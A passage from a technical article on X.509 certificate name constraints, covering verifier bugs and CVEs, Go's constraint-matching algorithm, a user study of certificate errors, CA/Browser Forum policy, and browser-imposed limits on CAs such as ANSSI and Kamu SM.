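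| Go | enforced for DNS names, IP addresses, email addresses and URIs | Go's 2026 tests |
| rustls | enforced for DNS names; URI constraints always rejected | RustSec |

OpenSSL may reject a valid certificate when an intermediate CA has more than one certificate. Suppose one of the intermediate's certificates permits only foo.com, another permits only example.com, and the leaf is for www.example.com. A verifier that checks constraints while building the chain will choose the second certificate. OpenSSL may choose the first and reject the leaf for violating its constraint, even though the second would complete a valid chain.

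Smaller libraries also have gaps. Mozilla's copy of a list of expected test failures for Botan, a C++ library, includes "IPv6 name constraints not implemented".

### Attacks on the checking code

A verifier reads constraints and names written by strangers, so a mistake in the code that compares them can be dangerous. OpenSSL's advisory of November 1, 2022 described one such mistake, CVE-2022-3602, in versions 3.0.0 to 3.0.6. To compare an email constraint with an address containing non-ASCII characters, OpenSSL had to decode the domain in the constraint. A malicious constraint in a CA certificate could make the decoder write four bytes past the end of its buffer, which could crash the program or possibly let the attacker run code.

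OpenSSL had announced the flaw as critical a week earlier but lowered the rating to high, partly because many systems have protections that would stop the attack. The attacker also needed a trusted CA to sign the malicious certificate, or a program that continued after failing to find a trusted chain. Even so, a library that didn't support name constraints would not have had this flaw.

Go's *Vulnerability Report* (October 29, 2025) describes a flaw, CVE-2025-58187, that made the time needed to check some certificates grow faster than their size. It affected any program that validates certificates from unknown sources. The library compared every name with every constraint, so *n* names and *c* constraints required up to *c* × *n* comparisons. An attacker could use up a machine's processing time by sending a certificate with thousands of names under a CA certificate with thousands of constraints.

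The first fix reduced the work in each comparison. The library had been splitting every domain name into labels just to check whether the name was valid. A change that the Go project credits to a report by Jakub Ciolek replaced this with a single pass over the characters. The change also began rejecting invalid DNS names, which Go had tolerated because some intermediates contained them, though no currently trusted intermediate did. The stricter rule caused trouble with real certificates, so Go again allows underscores and some other invalid characters.

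A later change replaced the algorithm itself, using a technique from David Benjamin of Google. The comments in Go's code describe how it works for DNS names:

1. Sort the constraints by reading each one from right to left. This puts a domain just before its own subdomains.
2. Go down the sorted list and delete any constraint that lies inside the one kept before it.
3. For each name in the certificate, use binary search, which halves the list at every step, to find the last constraint that sorts at or before the name. Check whether that constraint contains the name.

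If a CA may use example.com, mail.example.com, example.net and test.com, sorting the names from right to left gives example.com, mail.example.com, test.com, example.net. The second step deletes mail.example.com because example.com already covers it. A search for www.example.com then ends at example.com, which covers it too, so the name passes.

The deletion is needed for correctness as well as speed. If mail.example.com had stayed on the list, the search for www.example.com would have ended there, because "mail" sorts before "www" when read backwards. The verifier would have found no match and rejected a permitted name.

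When Go sorts the constraints, it puts the period ahead of every other character. In the usual character order, a hyphen comes before a period, so a-a.com would fall between a.com and a.a.com. The second step compares each constraint only with the last one it kept, so it would compare a.a.com with a-a.com and fail to detect that a.com covers a.a.com.

Sorting takes about *c* log₂ *c* comparisons and the searches about *n* log₂ *c*, for a total of

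(*c* + *n*) log₂ *c*

With 10,000 constraints and 10,000 names, the new method needs roughly 270,000 comparisons, while the old one could need 100 million. Go's developers also considered storing the constraints as a tree of labels, which could be even faster, but decided against it because an attacker could design constraints that made the tree use a lot of memory.

GnuTLS, a library that many Linux programs use, had the same weakness. According to the release notes for version 3.8.12, posted by Openwall (2026), certificates with "pathological amounts of name constraints" could exhaust a machine's resources, and the developers had reworked the algorithms. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in GnuTLS* (2026) lists the flaw as CVE-2025-14831.

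A simpler defence is to set a maximum number of comparisons and reject any certificate that exceeds it. Two of the x509-limbo tests consist of huge but valid sets of constraints, and the suite's expected result is rejection because so many verifiers rely on a maximum. Go's new algorithm can check these sets instead. A maximum is good enough in practice, since no honest CA needs that many constraints, but it causes verifiers to reject chains that comply with the standard.

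### Names that slip past a constraint

Other recent flaws let a constrained CA issue certificates for names its constraints forbid. Because of CVE-2025-61727, Go accepted a leaf certificate for \*.example.com even when the CA's certificate excluded test.example.com. Go's comparison code treated the asterisk as an ordinary label.

To close this gap, Go now keeps a second list of the excluded names with the first label removed, so test.example.com becomes .example.com. When the library finds a wildcard, it removes the asterisk and looks for the rest on this list, so \*.example.com matches and the leaf certificate fails validation. Removing one label is enough because a wildcard covers exactly one label.

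Rustls-webpki had the corresponding flaw in its permitted lists. RustSec's *Name constraints were accepted for certificates asserting a wildcard name* (2026) gives the example of a CA confined to accept.example.com issuing a certificate for \*.example.com, which the library would accept. That certificate would also cover reject.example.com and every other host directly under example.com. The safe rule is to accept a wildcard only if every name it could match is permitted, and to reject it if any of those names is excluded.

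GnuTLS had two more flaws. AISLE, the security company that discovered one of them, reports in *CVE-2026-3833* (2026) that GnuTLS treated capital and small letters as different when it compared names with constraints. DNS ignores case, so a CA forbidden to issue for bank.com could issue for BANK.com, and the certificate would work for the same site.

The second flaw was in how GnuTLS combined limits down a chain. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-42011* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, GnuTLS ignored a permitted list if the CAs higher up had only excluded lists. For example, if a root excludes gov.uk for everyone beneath it and an intermediate limits another CA to example.com, that CA should be able to issue certificates only for example.com. GnuTLS dropped the permitted list, so the CA could issue certificates for any name outside gov.uk. Red Hat opened its record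 of the flaw on May 6, 2026 and rated it medium.

RustSec notes that both rustls-webpki flaws can be exploited only after the signatures are verified, so an attacker would need a CA to issue a certificate it should not have. That requirement rules out ordinary criminals and explains why flaws like these tend to be rated moderate. But name constraints exist only to stop misissued certificates. With these flaws, a company that relies on a constraint to contain a stolen CA key loses that protection when the key is stolen.

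The test suites would not necessarily have caught these flaws. Go's 2021 beta passed all 8,750 BetterTLS tests while it had both the wildcard flaw and the slow algorithm. The suite combines correct and incorrect names in different fields, and it thoroughly covered the mistakes Netflix had seen, but developers have to think of wildcards, letter case or ten thousand constraints before they can add tests for them.

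### Programmers who see the error

Rejecting a certificate does little good if a person then accepts it anyway. During the NSS discussion, one participant suggested a setting to turn off constraint checking, for people whose CA had written a constraint by mistake. Nelson objected that the setting would let users accept certificates that an intermediate CA had issued in breach of its agreement with its parent CA. But programmers can still decide how their own code responds to an error.

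Ukrop, Kraus and Matyas (2020), in *Will You Trust This TLS Certificate*, tested how 75 people who work in IT judge different certificate errors. They recruited the participants at a 2018 conference for open-source developers in the Czech Republic. Each participant imagined adding a feature to the conference website that let visitors register through Google, Facebook and three other services. A small program connected to each service and printed a short message about its certificate. Participants could inspect the certificate and search the web for as long as they liked, then rated their trust from 0, "outright untrustworthy", to 6, enough to log in to their bank.

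In the name constraint case, the certificate was for accounts.google.com, but the root had confined the intermediate that signed it to names under api.google.com.

| Certificate | Mean trust (0 to 6) | Mean time spent (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 5.51 | 2.1 |
| Expired a week earlier | 2.43 | 1.75 |
| Broke a name constraint | 2.05 | 4.9 |
| Self-signed | 1.92 | 2.3 |
| Wrong host name | 0.68 | 2.6 |

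Participants spent about twice as long on the name constraint as on any other case and understood it least. Of the 67 who agreed to have their interviews recorded, 25 mentioned that something restricted the name, and only 10 said that the intermediate had not been allowed to issue the certificate. Nineteen gave a wrong explanation, and 14 admitted they didn't understand it. Some wrongly blamed the CA flag, the wildcard in the constraint or a missing intermediate. Sixty-one participants chose this case as the hardest.

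Ukrop and colleagues think participants trusted the certificate too much. An expired certificate was once genuine, whereas a violated name constraint may mean that a CA can no longer be trusted. It could also be a mistake, if Google had the constraint written too narrowly and then used the intermediate for another of its own sites. Seven participants suspected some kind of mistake and ten suspected an attack. A programmer can't tell which it is from the error message and so should refuse the connection. The score of about 2, which the scale describes as "suspicious", suggests that some programmers would accept the connection anyway.

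Participants misunderstood the error partly because OpenSSL's message read only "permitted subtree violation". The researchers gave 31 of the 75 participants a rewritten message with a link to a page explaining the problem, its risks and what to do next. Among those interviewed, 29% of the people who saw the rewritten message understood that the intermediate had exceeded its authority, compared with 5% of those who saw the original, and 25% suspected an attack, compared with 8%. Fewer of the people who saw the rewritten message needed to search the web (45% compared with 72%). They also trusted the certificate less, but the difference was not statistically significant.

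## How often CAs are constrained, and why most are not

Almost no CA on the public web has a name constraint, so few programmers will see the name-constraint error that confused participants in Ukrop's study.

### Two counts, twelve years apart

The best early measurement is *Analysis of the HTTPS Certificate Ecosystem* (2013), by Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues at the University of Michigan. They scanned the public IPv4 internet 110 times in the 14 months to August 2013 and collected the certificates that web servers presented. Most of their analysis uses a single scan, from March 22, 2013. At that date they knew of 1,832 valid CA certificates trusted by at least one major browser or operating system. These belonged to 683 organisations in 57 countries. Only a fifth of the organisations were commercial CAs, and the rest included universities, banks, government agencies, libraries and museums.

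Seven of the 1,832 certificates had name constraints. Three of those were Comodo's test certificates, which leaves four in real use:

| Holder of the constrained CA | Limit |
|---|---|
| Intel | a small number of Intel's domains |
| Louisiana State University Health System | a small number of affiliated domains |
| US State Department | any name except those under .mil |
| Hellenic Academic and Research Institutions CA | .gr, .eu, .edu and .org |

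Only the first two constraints limited a CA to names connected with its holder. The State Department's CA could still sign certificates for any bank, and the Greek CA could still sign them for any site under .org.

The figure of 683 organisations probably overstates how many could sign certificates on their own. The German research network DFN had issued CA certificates for 311 of them, mostly universities, and reportedly kept the private keys itself. But anyone who stole one of those keys could still have signed certificates for any website, because the CA certificates had no name constraints.

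In the newest comparable count, the CA/Browser Forum's *Discussion* (2025), a presentation to its working group on server certificates, found constraints in 12 of the 1,719 intermediates that Chrome trusts.

| | March 2013 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CA certificates counted | 1,832 | 1,719 |
| With name constraints | 7 (0.4%) | 12 (0.7%) |
| Of which | 3 were for testing | 9 contained the same key |

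The two counts used different methods, and the earlier one included roots, so the change from 0.4% to 0.7% doesn't mean much. The 12 certificates in the later count contain only four different keys, which belong to three CA owners. Those four keys had signed about 150 of the unexpired certificates known to the presenter's monitoring system, or roughly one in nine million.

### Path-length limits in practice

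Path-length limits were far more common than name constraints. Durumeric and colleagues found that 43% of CA certificates had no path-length limit, so more than half had one. An intermediate that signs only leaf certificates can keep a limit of zero however many customers it gains, whereas a list of names needs more upkeep.

The Michigan scans also found a path-length limit that kept a serious mistake from taking effect. The South Korean government had issued 1,395 CA certificates to libraries, museums and educational institutions ranging from elementary schools to universities. If those certificates had worked, the number of organisations able to sign for any website would have roughly tripled. But a CA certificate two levels above them had a path-length limit, so the verifier's counter had already reached zero, and browsers would have rejected anything these institutions signed.

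One elementary school's key was only 512 bits long, and a researcher worked out the private key a few hours after the certificate expired. If an attacker had done this sooner, only the path-length limit would have protected users from forged certificates, and software that ignored the limit would have accepted them.

### The deadlock over critical marking

A parent CA that adds a name constraint must choose whether to mark it critical. For years neither option was good, because much software didn't support the extension.

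| Parent's choice | Software that supports constraints | Software that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | accepts any name | accepts any name |
| Non-critical constraint | accepts only allowed names | accepts any name |
| Critical constraint | accepts only allowed names | rejects the chain |

In the 2010 discussion of Mozilla's name constraint bug, nelson predicted that few CAs would use constraints until a majority of current software supported them. Browser makers had little reason to add support quickly, since hardly any certificates contained a constraint. In 2013, Durumeric and colleagues reported that Safari, and Chrome on Mac computers, still rejected chains with critical name constraints. A CA that marked its constraints critical, as RFC 5280 requires, would have made its customer's websites fail for most people with a Mac, and the customer would have blamed the CA.

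As the table suggests, a non-critical constraint protects some users and leaves everyone else as well off as they would be with no constraint. The CA/Browser Forum adopted this solution for its Baseline Requirements, the rules for publicly trusted website certificates. Its *Ballot 75* (2012) changed the requirement to mark name constraints critical into a recommendation, as an explicit exception to RFC 5280. Kathleen Wilson of Mozilla proposed the ballot, and Adam Langley was one of its two endorsers.

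Sixteen members, including Apple, voted in favour and one, Chunghwa Telecom, voted against, according to the result quoted in *Ballot 75 and Emergency Ballot 77* (Palmer, 2012). The exception was supposed to last until software used by "a substantial portion of Relying Parties worldwide" supported the extension. The major browsers now support it, but the requirements still let a CA leave a constraint non-critical when older applications need it.

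Current software also gives CAs a reason to use the exception. The Baseline Requirements say that a constrained intermediate's permitted list must include a distinguished name as well as any domains, and Go programs reject that combination when the extension is critical. A CA that wants its customers' sites to work with Go therefore has to mark the constraint non-critical.

Let's Encrypt ran into a similar problem with Windows XP. When it started in 2015, browsers did not yet include its root, so it relied on a signature from an older CA, IdenTrust. The intermediates that IdenTrust signed excluded .mil, the US military's domain, probably because IdenTrust also supplied certificates for dealings with the US Department of Defense. Few people outside the military need a .mil certificate, so Let's Encrypt lost almost no customers to the exclusion. But Windows XP mishandled the constraint, and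 browsers that relied on XP to check certificates rejected every site that used Let's Encrypt. In March 2016 Let's Encrypt switched to new intermediates without the exclusion, and its certificates began to work on XP.

This was about the mildest constraint a CA could have, and it still cut off a whole operating system. A CA that sells to the general public would need a very good reason to risk that.

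### What makes an intermediate "technically constrained"

The CA/Browser Forum also tried to encourage constraints by offering something in return. The idea came from Mozilla, where Wilson (2012) proposed that an intermediate run by an outside organisation should count as "technically constrained" if its certificate limited both its purposes and its names. Another extension, extended key usage, lists the purposes that certificates further down the chain may serve, such as identifying websites or protecting email. An intermediate allowed to certify websites would also need a constraint on DNS names.

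CA/Browser Forum (2013) added this category to the Baseline Requirements through Ballot 105. In *Name Constraints, Auditing and EKU*, a participant noticed that a draft of the rules would have let an intermediate qualify by excluding a single domain such as foo.com, even though it could still sign for google.com. The State Department's intermediate, which could sign for everything outside .mil, would also have qualified.

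The present requirements close the hole by making the parent deal with each type of name:

- **DNS names.** The parent must list at least one permitted domain or exclude all DNS names. For each permitted domain, it must confirm that the applicant registered the domain or is acting for whoever did.
- **IP addresses.** The parent must list at least one permitted range, after confirming the applicant's right to it, or exclude all addresses.
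- **Distinguished names.** The parent must list at least one permitted name, after checking details such as the organisation's name, so the intermediate can't issue certificates in another company's name.

In return, a constrained intermediate is exempt from the full outside audit that other intermediates must pass. Instead, its parent CA monitors it and checks a random sample of its certificates (3% of them, and at least one) at least once a quarter. Since 2017, a constrained intermediate can also skip checking CAA records, which list the CAs a domain owner allows, if its contract with the customer provides for this.

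The argument for lighter audits was that a constrained intermediate can do only limited damage. A participant in *Technically Constrained BR amendments* compared stealing the intermediate's key to stealing a company's password for its CA account, since either would let the thief get certificates only for that company's domains. The participant admitted that not all software enforced name constraints, but expected this to be fixed soon.

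That weakness matters more in combination with Ballot 75. A non-critical constraint by itself makes nobody less safe, but when it excuses an intermediate from an audit, people whose software ignores name constraints lose the audit's protection and get none from the constraint. This was a real problem in 2013, when it affected Safari users, but it is a much smaller one now.

Some CAs, like Let's Encrypt's E5, have more than one certificate, and a constraint may be in only one of them. For this reason, a reply in Buschart's *Your opinion on misissuance under name constrained ICAs* (2021) interpreted RFC 5280's rule on name constraints as an instruction to verifiers. On this view, a leaf certificate that violates the constraint in one intermediate certificate isn't necessarily improper, because it may be valid through another.

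Duplicates of this kind are common. Durumeric and colleagues found that 380 of their 1,832 CA certificates shared a name and key with at least one other.

### Unused scope

A CA like R12, which will serve anyone with a domain, can't have a useful permitted list. But most CAs in 2013 served far fewer people, and 40 intermediates had directly signed more than 90% of trusted certificates. Parent CAs could have constrained nearly all the others while affecting less than a tenth of the certificates in use.

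Kasten (2015), in *Server Authentication on the Past, Present, and Future Internet*, found that 90% of CAs had signed certificates for names in fewer than ten top-level domains (endings such as .com and .de). Only 35% had ever signed one for a .com name. TURKTRUST was typical of the smaller CAs. All 487 of its certificates in the Michigan scans were for Turkish organisations or the Turkish government.

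A CA may later need to issue certificates for domains unlike those it has signed for in the past. TURKTRUST might have wanted to sell to a Turkish company with a .com address, and a constraint to .tr would have prevented it. But a university or a bank that signs only for itself has no such plans, so the commercial argument explains why the largest CAs are unconstrained but not why nearly all the others were.

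### Customers whose names change

Those other CAs are more likely unconstrained because constraints are awkward to maintain. Suppose Example Inc runs an intermediate confined to example.com and then buys a company that uses example.net. The parent CA can't edit a certificate it has already signed, so it has to check the new domain and sign a new intermediate certificate. Example Inc then has to install that certificate on each server that needs it. If the parent keeps its root key offline, as Let's Encrypt does, someone also has to bring the key out of storage.

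Selling a domain is worse, because the old certificate keeps permitting it. The intermediate could still sign for example.com, possibly for years, and the new owner would have no say. The Baseline Requirements have been shortening the time a CA may rely on its check of a domain. According to CA/Browser Forum, the limit is 200 days as of March 2026 and will fall to 10 days in March 2029. An intermediate often lasts for years, and a complaint in the 2025 presentation was that the requirements don't make clear how its lifetime relates to those deadlines.

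Most companies can get the same result without running a CA. The Baseline Requirements let a CA appoint a customer as an "Enterprise RA", who then checks certificate requests from its own organisation. The CA keeps the signing key and must confirm that every requested name is inside the domains it has verified for that customer. When Example Inc buys example.net, the CA verifies the new domain and updates its records, and no intermediate has to change.

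This arrangement also works with every browser, old or new, because the CA applies the limit before it signs. However, verifiers cannot check the limit. If the CA's software fails or someone steals its key, the limit no longer applies, whereas a name constraint would still hold in any software that enforced it. A company with an Enterprise RA account also depends on its CA for every certificate. That seems a minor drawback for most companies, which would otherwise have to guard a CA key and keep up with the rules for using it.

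### CNNIC and MCS Holdings

The riskiest arrangement is to hand over a working CA and limit it only by contract. In March 2015 Google discovered certificates for several of its domains that it had not requested. MCS Holdings, an Egyptian company, had issued them with an intermediate certificate from CNNIC, which runs China's .cn domain and was then a publicly trusted CA.

CNNIC said its contract allowed MCS to issue certificates only for domains MCS had registered, but the intermediate certificate did not contain that limit. MCS had put the private key in a firewall that inspected encrypted traffic, and the firewall generated certificates for the sites its users visited, including Google's.

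TURKTRUST's customer had used its accidental intermediate in much the same way, but CNNIC had meant to create a CA and had already decided which names that CA could issue certificates for. Listing those names in the CA's certificate as a name constraint would have taken little extra work. Firefox and other software that enforced name constraints would then have rejected the Google certificates.

The contract gave CNNIC grounds for complaint afterwards, but it protected neither CNNIC nor the people whose connections the firewall intercepted. Within weeks, Google decided to remove CNNIC's roots from its products, and Mozilla decided to reject certificates that CNNIC issued from then on. A name constraint would have been much less of a burden to CNNIC than losing its place in browsers.

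### From exemption to disclosure

Browser makers now rely more on knowing about every intermediate. When Durumeric's team ran its scans, there was no public list of intermediates, and nobody outside a CA could be sure how many it had created. In *CA/Communications*, Mozilla told CAs to disclose them all by April 15, 2018, in the Common CA Database (CCADB), which several browser makers share. Mozilla exempted only intermediates that were limited both to certain purposes and to names in domains the CA had validated. Monitors had already found over 200 certificates that didn't comply.

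Exempting constrained intermediates from disclosure was odd, because outsiders can't check whether a constraint is correct if they can't see the certificate. An editor of Mozilla's *CA/Application Instructions* later removed "name constraints" from its description of the intermediates CAs could leave out. Under the shared CCADB policy, CA owners must now disclose all their intermediates. Mozilla also expects constrained intermediates to follow the Baseline Requirements in every other respect, so a CA gains little from a constraint beyond a lighter audit.

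The 2025 presentation recommended abolishing the "technically constrained" category, along with its exemptions from audits and CAA checks, on the grounds that the exemptions reduce transparency, weaken security, and are out of line with what browser makers already require. CA/Browser Forum's *Minutes of the F2F 66 Meeting in Warsaw, Poland* (2025) record general support for the proposal. When Dean Coclin of the CA DigiCert asked why such a small group had attracted attention, the presenter answered that the concern was risk rather than numbers. Martijn Katerbarg of Sectigo, another CA, thought the small numbers should make the category easy to drop.

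The proposal is reasonable as far as the exemptions go. A name constraint limits which names an intermediate can sign for, but it is a poor substitute for an audit, which also examines how the intermediate protects its key and whether it checks requests properly. If the category were abolished, a fully audited CA could still carry name constraints, but the main incentive the industry has offered for using them would be gone. After twelve years of that incentive, only three CA owners had any in Chrome.

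Limits on what a CA's certificates can be used for are much more common. At the same meeting, Ben Wilson of Mozilla mentioned more than 600 intermediates that extended key usage restricts to purposes other than websites. A CA that issues only email certificates can keep that limit for as long as it operates, whatever its customers buy or sell.

None of the ballots that CA/Browser Forum posted between June and October 2026 would abolish the category.

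## Constraints set by browsers and operating systems

A browser, an operating system, or a company that manages its own computers can set its own rule to reject a CA's certificates outside certain domains, even if no other CA has constrained that CA. Such a rule is often the only reliable limit on a trust anchor, because there is no higher CA to constrain it.

### Limits on a trust anchor

A root certificate can carry a name constraint. The Greek academic CA in the 2013 count has such a root, which Mozilla added to its list. But RFC 5280's algorithm takes only a name and a public key from a trust anchor, not the extensions in its certificate. RFC 5280 calls those extensions "recommended inputs", which software is free to process or ignore. An intermediate's limits are binding because a parent CA signed them, but a root signs its own certificate, so whoever installs it decides how far to trust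 it.

Mozilla has chosen to make Firefox apply name constraints in trusted roots. One test in its source code uses a root constrained to example.com and an intermediate constrained to example.org. The test passes only if Firefox rejects a leaf certificate for example.org. The intermediate's constraint allows that name, so Firefox must apply the root's constraint to reject it.

A more dependable method is for the verifier to supply its own starting values. The permitted set *P*₀ normally contains every name and the excluded set *E*₀ contains none, but RFC 5280 makes both of them inputs, called initial-permitted-subtrees and initial-excluded-subtrees. Suppose a company runs a CA for its internal websites, all under internal.example.com. The root signs one intermediate, which signs the leaf certificates. For that root, the company's laptops could start with these values:

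| Starting value | Usual setting | For the company's CA |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted DNS names | all | internal.example.com |
| Permitted IP addresses | all | none |
| Permitted email addresses | all | none |
| Permitted distinguished names | all | all |
| Path-length counter | *n* | 1 |

A permitted list in a certificate can't express the two "none" entries. A verifier that starts with an empty set of permitted names for a given type rejects any certificate containing a name of that type.

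The last row is harder to apply because RFC 5280 has no input for depth. Cooper and colleagues suggest that a program could change how it sets the depth counter for a particular anchor. Verifiers also don't have to let anyone set the name inputs, so the method is available only where a programmer has provided it.

Two documents from 2010 were meant to make such limits portable. One of them, *Trust Anchor Format* (Housley, Ashmore and Wallace, 2010), usually cited as RFC 5914, defines a record for storing a trust anchor together with its limits, including name constraints and a path-length limit. A limit in the record replaces the corresponding one in the anchor's certificate. The record is separate from the certificate, so changing it doesn't invalidate the certificate's signature. Whoever keeps the list of anchors can therefore loosen a root's own limits as well as tighten them. Programs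 that use the list should only tighten the limits, by permitting fewer names, excluding more or lowering the path-length limit.

Ashmore and Wallace (2010), in *Using Trust Anchor Constraints during Certification Path Processing*, or RFC 5937, explained how to combine these limits with the verifier's own. If *p*ₐ and *e*ₐ are the names the anchor's limits permit and exclude, and *p*ᵥ and *e*ᵥ are the verifier's, then

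*P*₀ = *p*ₐ ∩ *p*ᵥ

*E*₀ = *e*ₐ ∪ *e*ᵥ

This is the same rule that combines the limits of two certificates in a chain, applied one step earlier, at the trust anchor. A verifier may offer an option to turn off the anchor's limits, but a verifier without that option must always enforce them.

To limit depth, Ashmore and Wallace start the path-length counter at the anchor's limit. Their instructions mistakenly put this step before RFC 5280's own initialisation, which resets the counter to *n*, so a programmer has to apply the anchor's limit afterwards. Alternatively, they suggest leaving the checking code unchanged and counting the certificates in the finished chain, provided the code returns it.

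### Three government CAs

Browser makers have used the cruder method of hard-coding the domains allowed for a particular CA. In the first case, Google discovered on December 3, 2013 that an intermediate under ANSSI, the French government's cybersecurity agency, had issued unauthorised certificates for several Google domains. According to Google's *Further improving digital certificate security* (2013), ANSSI found that the intermediate had been used in a commercial device to inspect encrypted traffic on a private network, "with the knowledge of the users". Google blocked the intermediate immediately. On December 12, it announced that Chrome would limit the whole ANSSI CA to 13 top-level domains, consisting of .fr and those of French overseas territories, such as .re for Réunion.

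Mozilla first planned a much narrower constraint than Google's. In *Hard code ANSSI(DCISS) to french gov dns space*, cviecco proposed confining the root to gouv.fr, the French government's domain. ANSSI asked Mozilla to use Google's list instead, because the courts, the universities and Parliament also used its certificates and had names outside gouv.fr. Mozilla agreed. The wider list kept those sites working, but it also covers google.fr and every French bank.

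In a more serious case, Google found forged certificates on July 2, 2014 from the National Informatics Centre (NIC), a government body with intermediates under India's Controller of Certifying Authorities (India CCA). The Hacker News' *Google catches Indian Government Agency with Fake Digital Certificates* (2014) explained that Internet Explorer and Chrome on Windows trusted India CCA because Microsoft's list of roots included it. India CCA revoked NIC's intermediates by July 3. On July 8 it told Google that someone had compromised NIC's issuing process and that NIC had issued four bad certificates, three for Google domains and one for Yahoo, according to SiliconIndia's *National Informatics Centre Comes Under Dark Cloud*. Google already knew of others, and Gheorghe (2014), in *Google Blocks Rogue Digital Certificates from India*, quotes Adam Langley's conclusion that "the scope of the breach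 is unknown".

The best argument for limiting the whole CA is that revoking known certificates does not protect against unknown ones. agl (2014) put the limit, written for Chromium's *net* component, up for review on July 9, a week after the discovery. The code allowed seven domains, including three for government and academic sites and the domains of the Reserve Bank of India and the Bank of India.

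Kamu SM, a Turkish government CA that had done nothing wrong, applied to join Mozilla's list, and Mozilla accepted it in 2017 on condition that it stay within nine Turkish domains. In the discussion under Kathleen Wilson's *Add "TUBITAK Kamu SM SSL Kok Sertifikasi"*, the developer Kai Engert thought this was the first time Mozilla had imposed its own limit on a CA from the start. Wilson offered to add the root first and the limit later, but Engert objected that users would then have software that trusted the CA without any limit. Mozilla released both together in Firefox 54, after Kamu SM had tried a test version.

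| CA | Domains allowed at first | Present status |
|---|---|---|
| ANSSI | .fr, .gp, .gf, .mq, .re, .yt, .pm, .bl, .mf, .wf, .pf, .nc, .tf | limit still in Chromium 139; root removed from Firefox 51 |
| India CCA | ac.in, bankofindia.co.in, gov.in, ncode.in, nic.in, rbi.org.in, tcs.co.in | no longer in Chromium; the last of its three roots expired in March 2024 |
| Kamu SM | bel.tr, edu.tr, gov.tr, k12.tr, kep.tr, mil.tr, org.tr, pol.tr, tsk.tr | widened to everything under .tr |

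The Chromium code in Debian's *cert_verify_proc.cc* identifies ANSSI by a fingerprint of its public key and looks for that key anywhere in the chain. The limit therefore also applies to a second certificate for the same CA, which could avoid a limit written only into the first. However, the check skips IP addresses and names outside the known top-level domains so that internal server names keep working. Like an ordinary constraint that mentions only DNS names, it therefore leaves IP addresses unrestricted.

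Mozilla's code for Kamu SM puts a period in front of each domain. Ryan Sleevi reviewed the code and noted that the period would stop the CA from issuing certificates for gov.tr itself, though it was unclear whether anyone wanted that.

Limits in a browser's code are easily lost when someone else reuses its list of roots. Mozilla publishes its list as a file, which other companies build into their products. The file doesn't contain the limit on Kamu SM, so a company that copies only the file trusts Kamu SM for every domain. Mozilla's *CA/Additional Trust Changes* lists such extra rules for anyone who copies the file, but Mozilla doesn't promise to consider their needs. Mozilla has since added one other kind of limit to the file, a date after which newly issued certificates from a root aren't trusted.

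Chrome now stores limits beside each anchor in its own root list, much as RFC 5914 proposed. Chromium's *Add Chrome Root Store index-based constraints for Merkle Tree Certs* (2026) would extend the format to a new type of certificate, each of which has a serial position in a log. Chrome would then reject certificates before or after a given position.

### Limiting a company's own CA

The company with the internal.example.com CA can't edit Chrome's code, and its root may have no constraint. It could make a new root with one, but some software would ignore the constraint.

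One way round this is to turn the root into an intermediate. The company creates a second root and uses it to sign a copy of the old root's certificate, with a constraint to internal.example.com higher in the chain. *Undocumented Windows Feature* describes a method that puts the constraint in the new root, and the copy differs from the original only in its issuer and signature. It is safer to put the constraint in an intermediate between the two, where every verifier must process it. The company should also remove the old root from its laptops, because a verifier could otherwise build a chain to it and bypass the constraint. The copy has a new fingerprint, which can cause problems for programs that recognise a CA by its fingerprint.

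Windows can apply name constraints more directly, through one of the properties it stores with each certificate. Microsoft's documentation lists this property as number 84, and its name suggests that Microsoft meant it for the public roots it distributes. *Undocumented Windows Feature* found no public root that used it, but the property works. In a test, the Windows tool certutil attached an exclusion of .github.io to the root that GitHub's hosting service relied on, and Chromium then refused to open a site under that domain.

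The method has a serious gap for public roots because Windows downloads many of them only when it first needs them to check a certificate. Namecoin's *CTLPop* (2021) points out that an administrator can't attach a constraint before that first use. One remedy is to download the full set in advance. The company in the example doesn't have this problem because it installs its own root.

Chromium 139 uses the operating system's certificate checker only on Android and iOS, so the 2021 test doesn't prove that Chrome on Windows still applies the property. Chrome has an enterprise policy for adding a CA together with its constraints, and its source code has a matching data type, CertificateWithConstraints. An administrator can use the policy to confine the CA to internal.example.com in every managed copy of Chrome. If the company also installs the root in Windows for its mail program, that program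 trusts the CA without the limit.

Linux has less support for constraints stored outside the certificate. GnuTLS and p11-kit, which lets programs share one list of trusted certificates, both support them, but according to *Undocumented Windows Feature*, this worked on only a few Linux distributions and in no major browser. NSS could also apply such constraints, but only if it was recompiled.

### Inferring limits from past certificates

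A company knows which names its own CA needs, but a browser maker has to find this out for more than a thousand CAs. Mozilla's first plan for ANSSI shows how easily a browser maker can guess wrong. In *CAge*, Kasten, Wustrow and Halderman (2013) proposed inferring each CA's limits from the certificates it had already issued.

One proposal for browsers to restrict CAs drew on a scan of the internet's secure web servers, which found 1,207 CAs that could sign for any domain. Of these, 65.8% had directly signed certificates in one top-level domain or none. The basic rule was to let a CA sign in a top-level domain only if it had done so before. When a certificate broke the rule, the browser would warn the user and offer to report it.

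To measure the benefit, Kasten and colleagues counted how many sites an attacker could impersonate after taking over each CA, and added the counts up:

attack surface = Σ domains(*c*), summed over every CA *c*

Here domains(*c*) is the number of existing secure domains for which browsers would accept a certificate from *c*. Without limits, every CA's count includes all existing secure domains. With limits, a CA that had signed only for 100 names under .com would have a count of 1.3 million, the number of secure .com domains.

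The basic rule reduced the total by 75%, so the average CA could impersonate a quarter of the secure web instead of all of it. A stricter rule, which required more than 25 domains in a top-level domain before allowing it, reduced the total by 89%.

The measure treats every CA as equally likely to be compromised, so it gives most weight to the many small ones. The rule does little to restrict the large ones, since all but two of the 20 largest had signed certificates in over 100 top-level domains. In March 2011 an attacker obtained forged .com certificates from a Comodo CA that had already signed over 25,000 .com certificates, and the rule would have allowed the forgeries. It would have caught the forged *.google.com certificate from the Dutch CA DigiNotar later that year, because a survey from the year before had found no .com certificates signed by the CA that issued it.

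A second scan in April 2012, six months after the first, measured the false alarms. The basic rule fitted 99.84% of newly issued certificates. The other 1,506 work out to about eight exceptions a day, out of roughly 940,000 new certificates, which is few enough for people to check by hand. Kasten and colleagues report only that rules that cut the attack surface nearly tenfold left 99% of CA activity unhindered.

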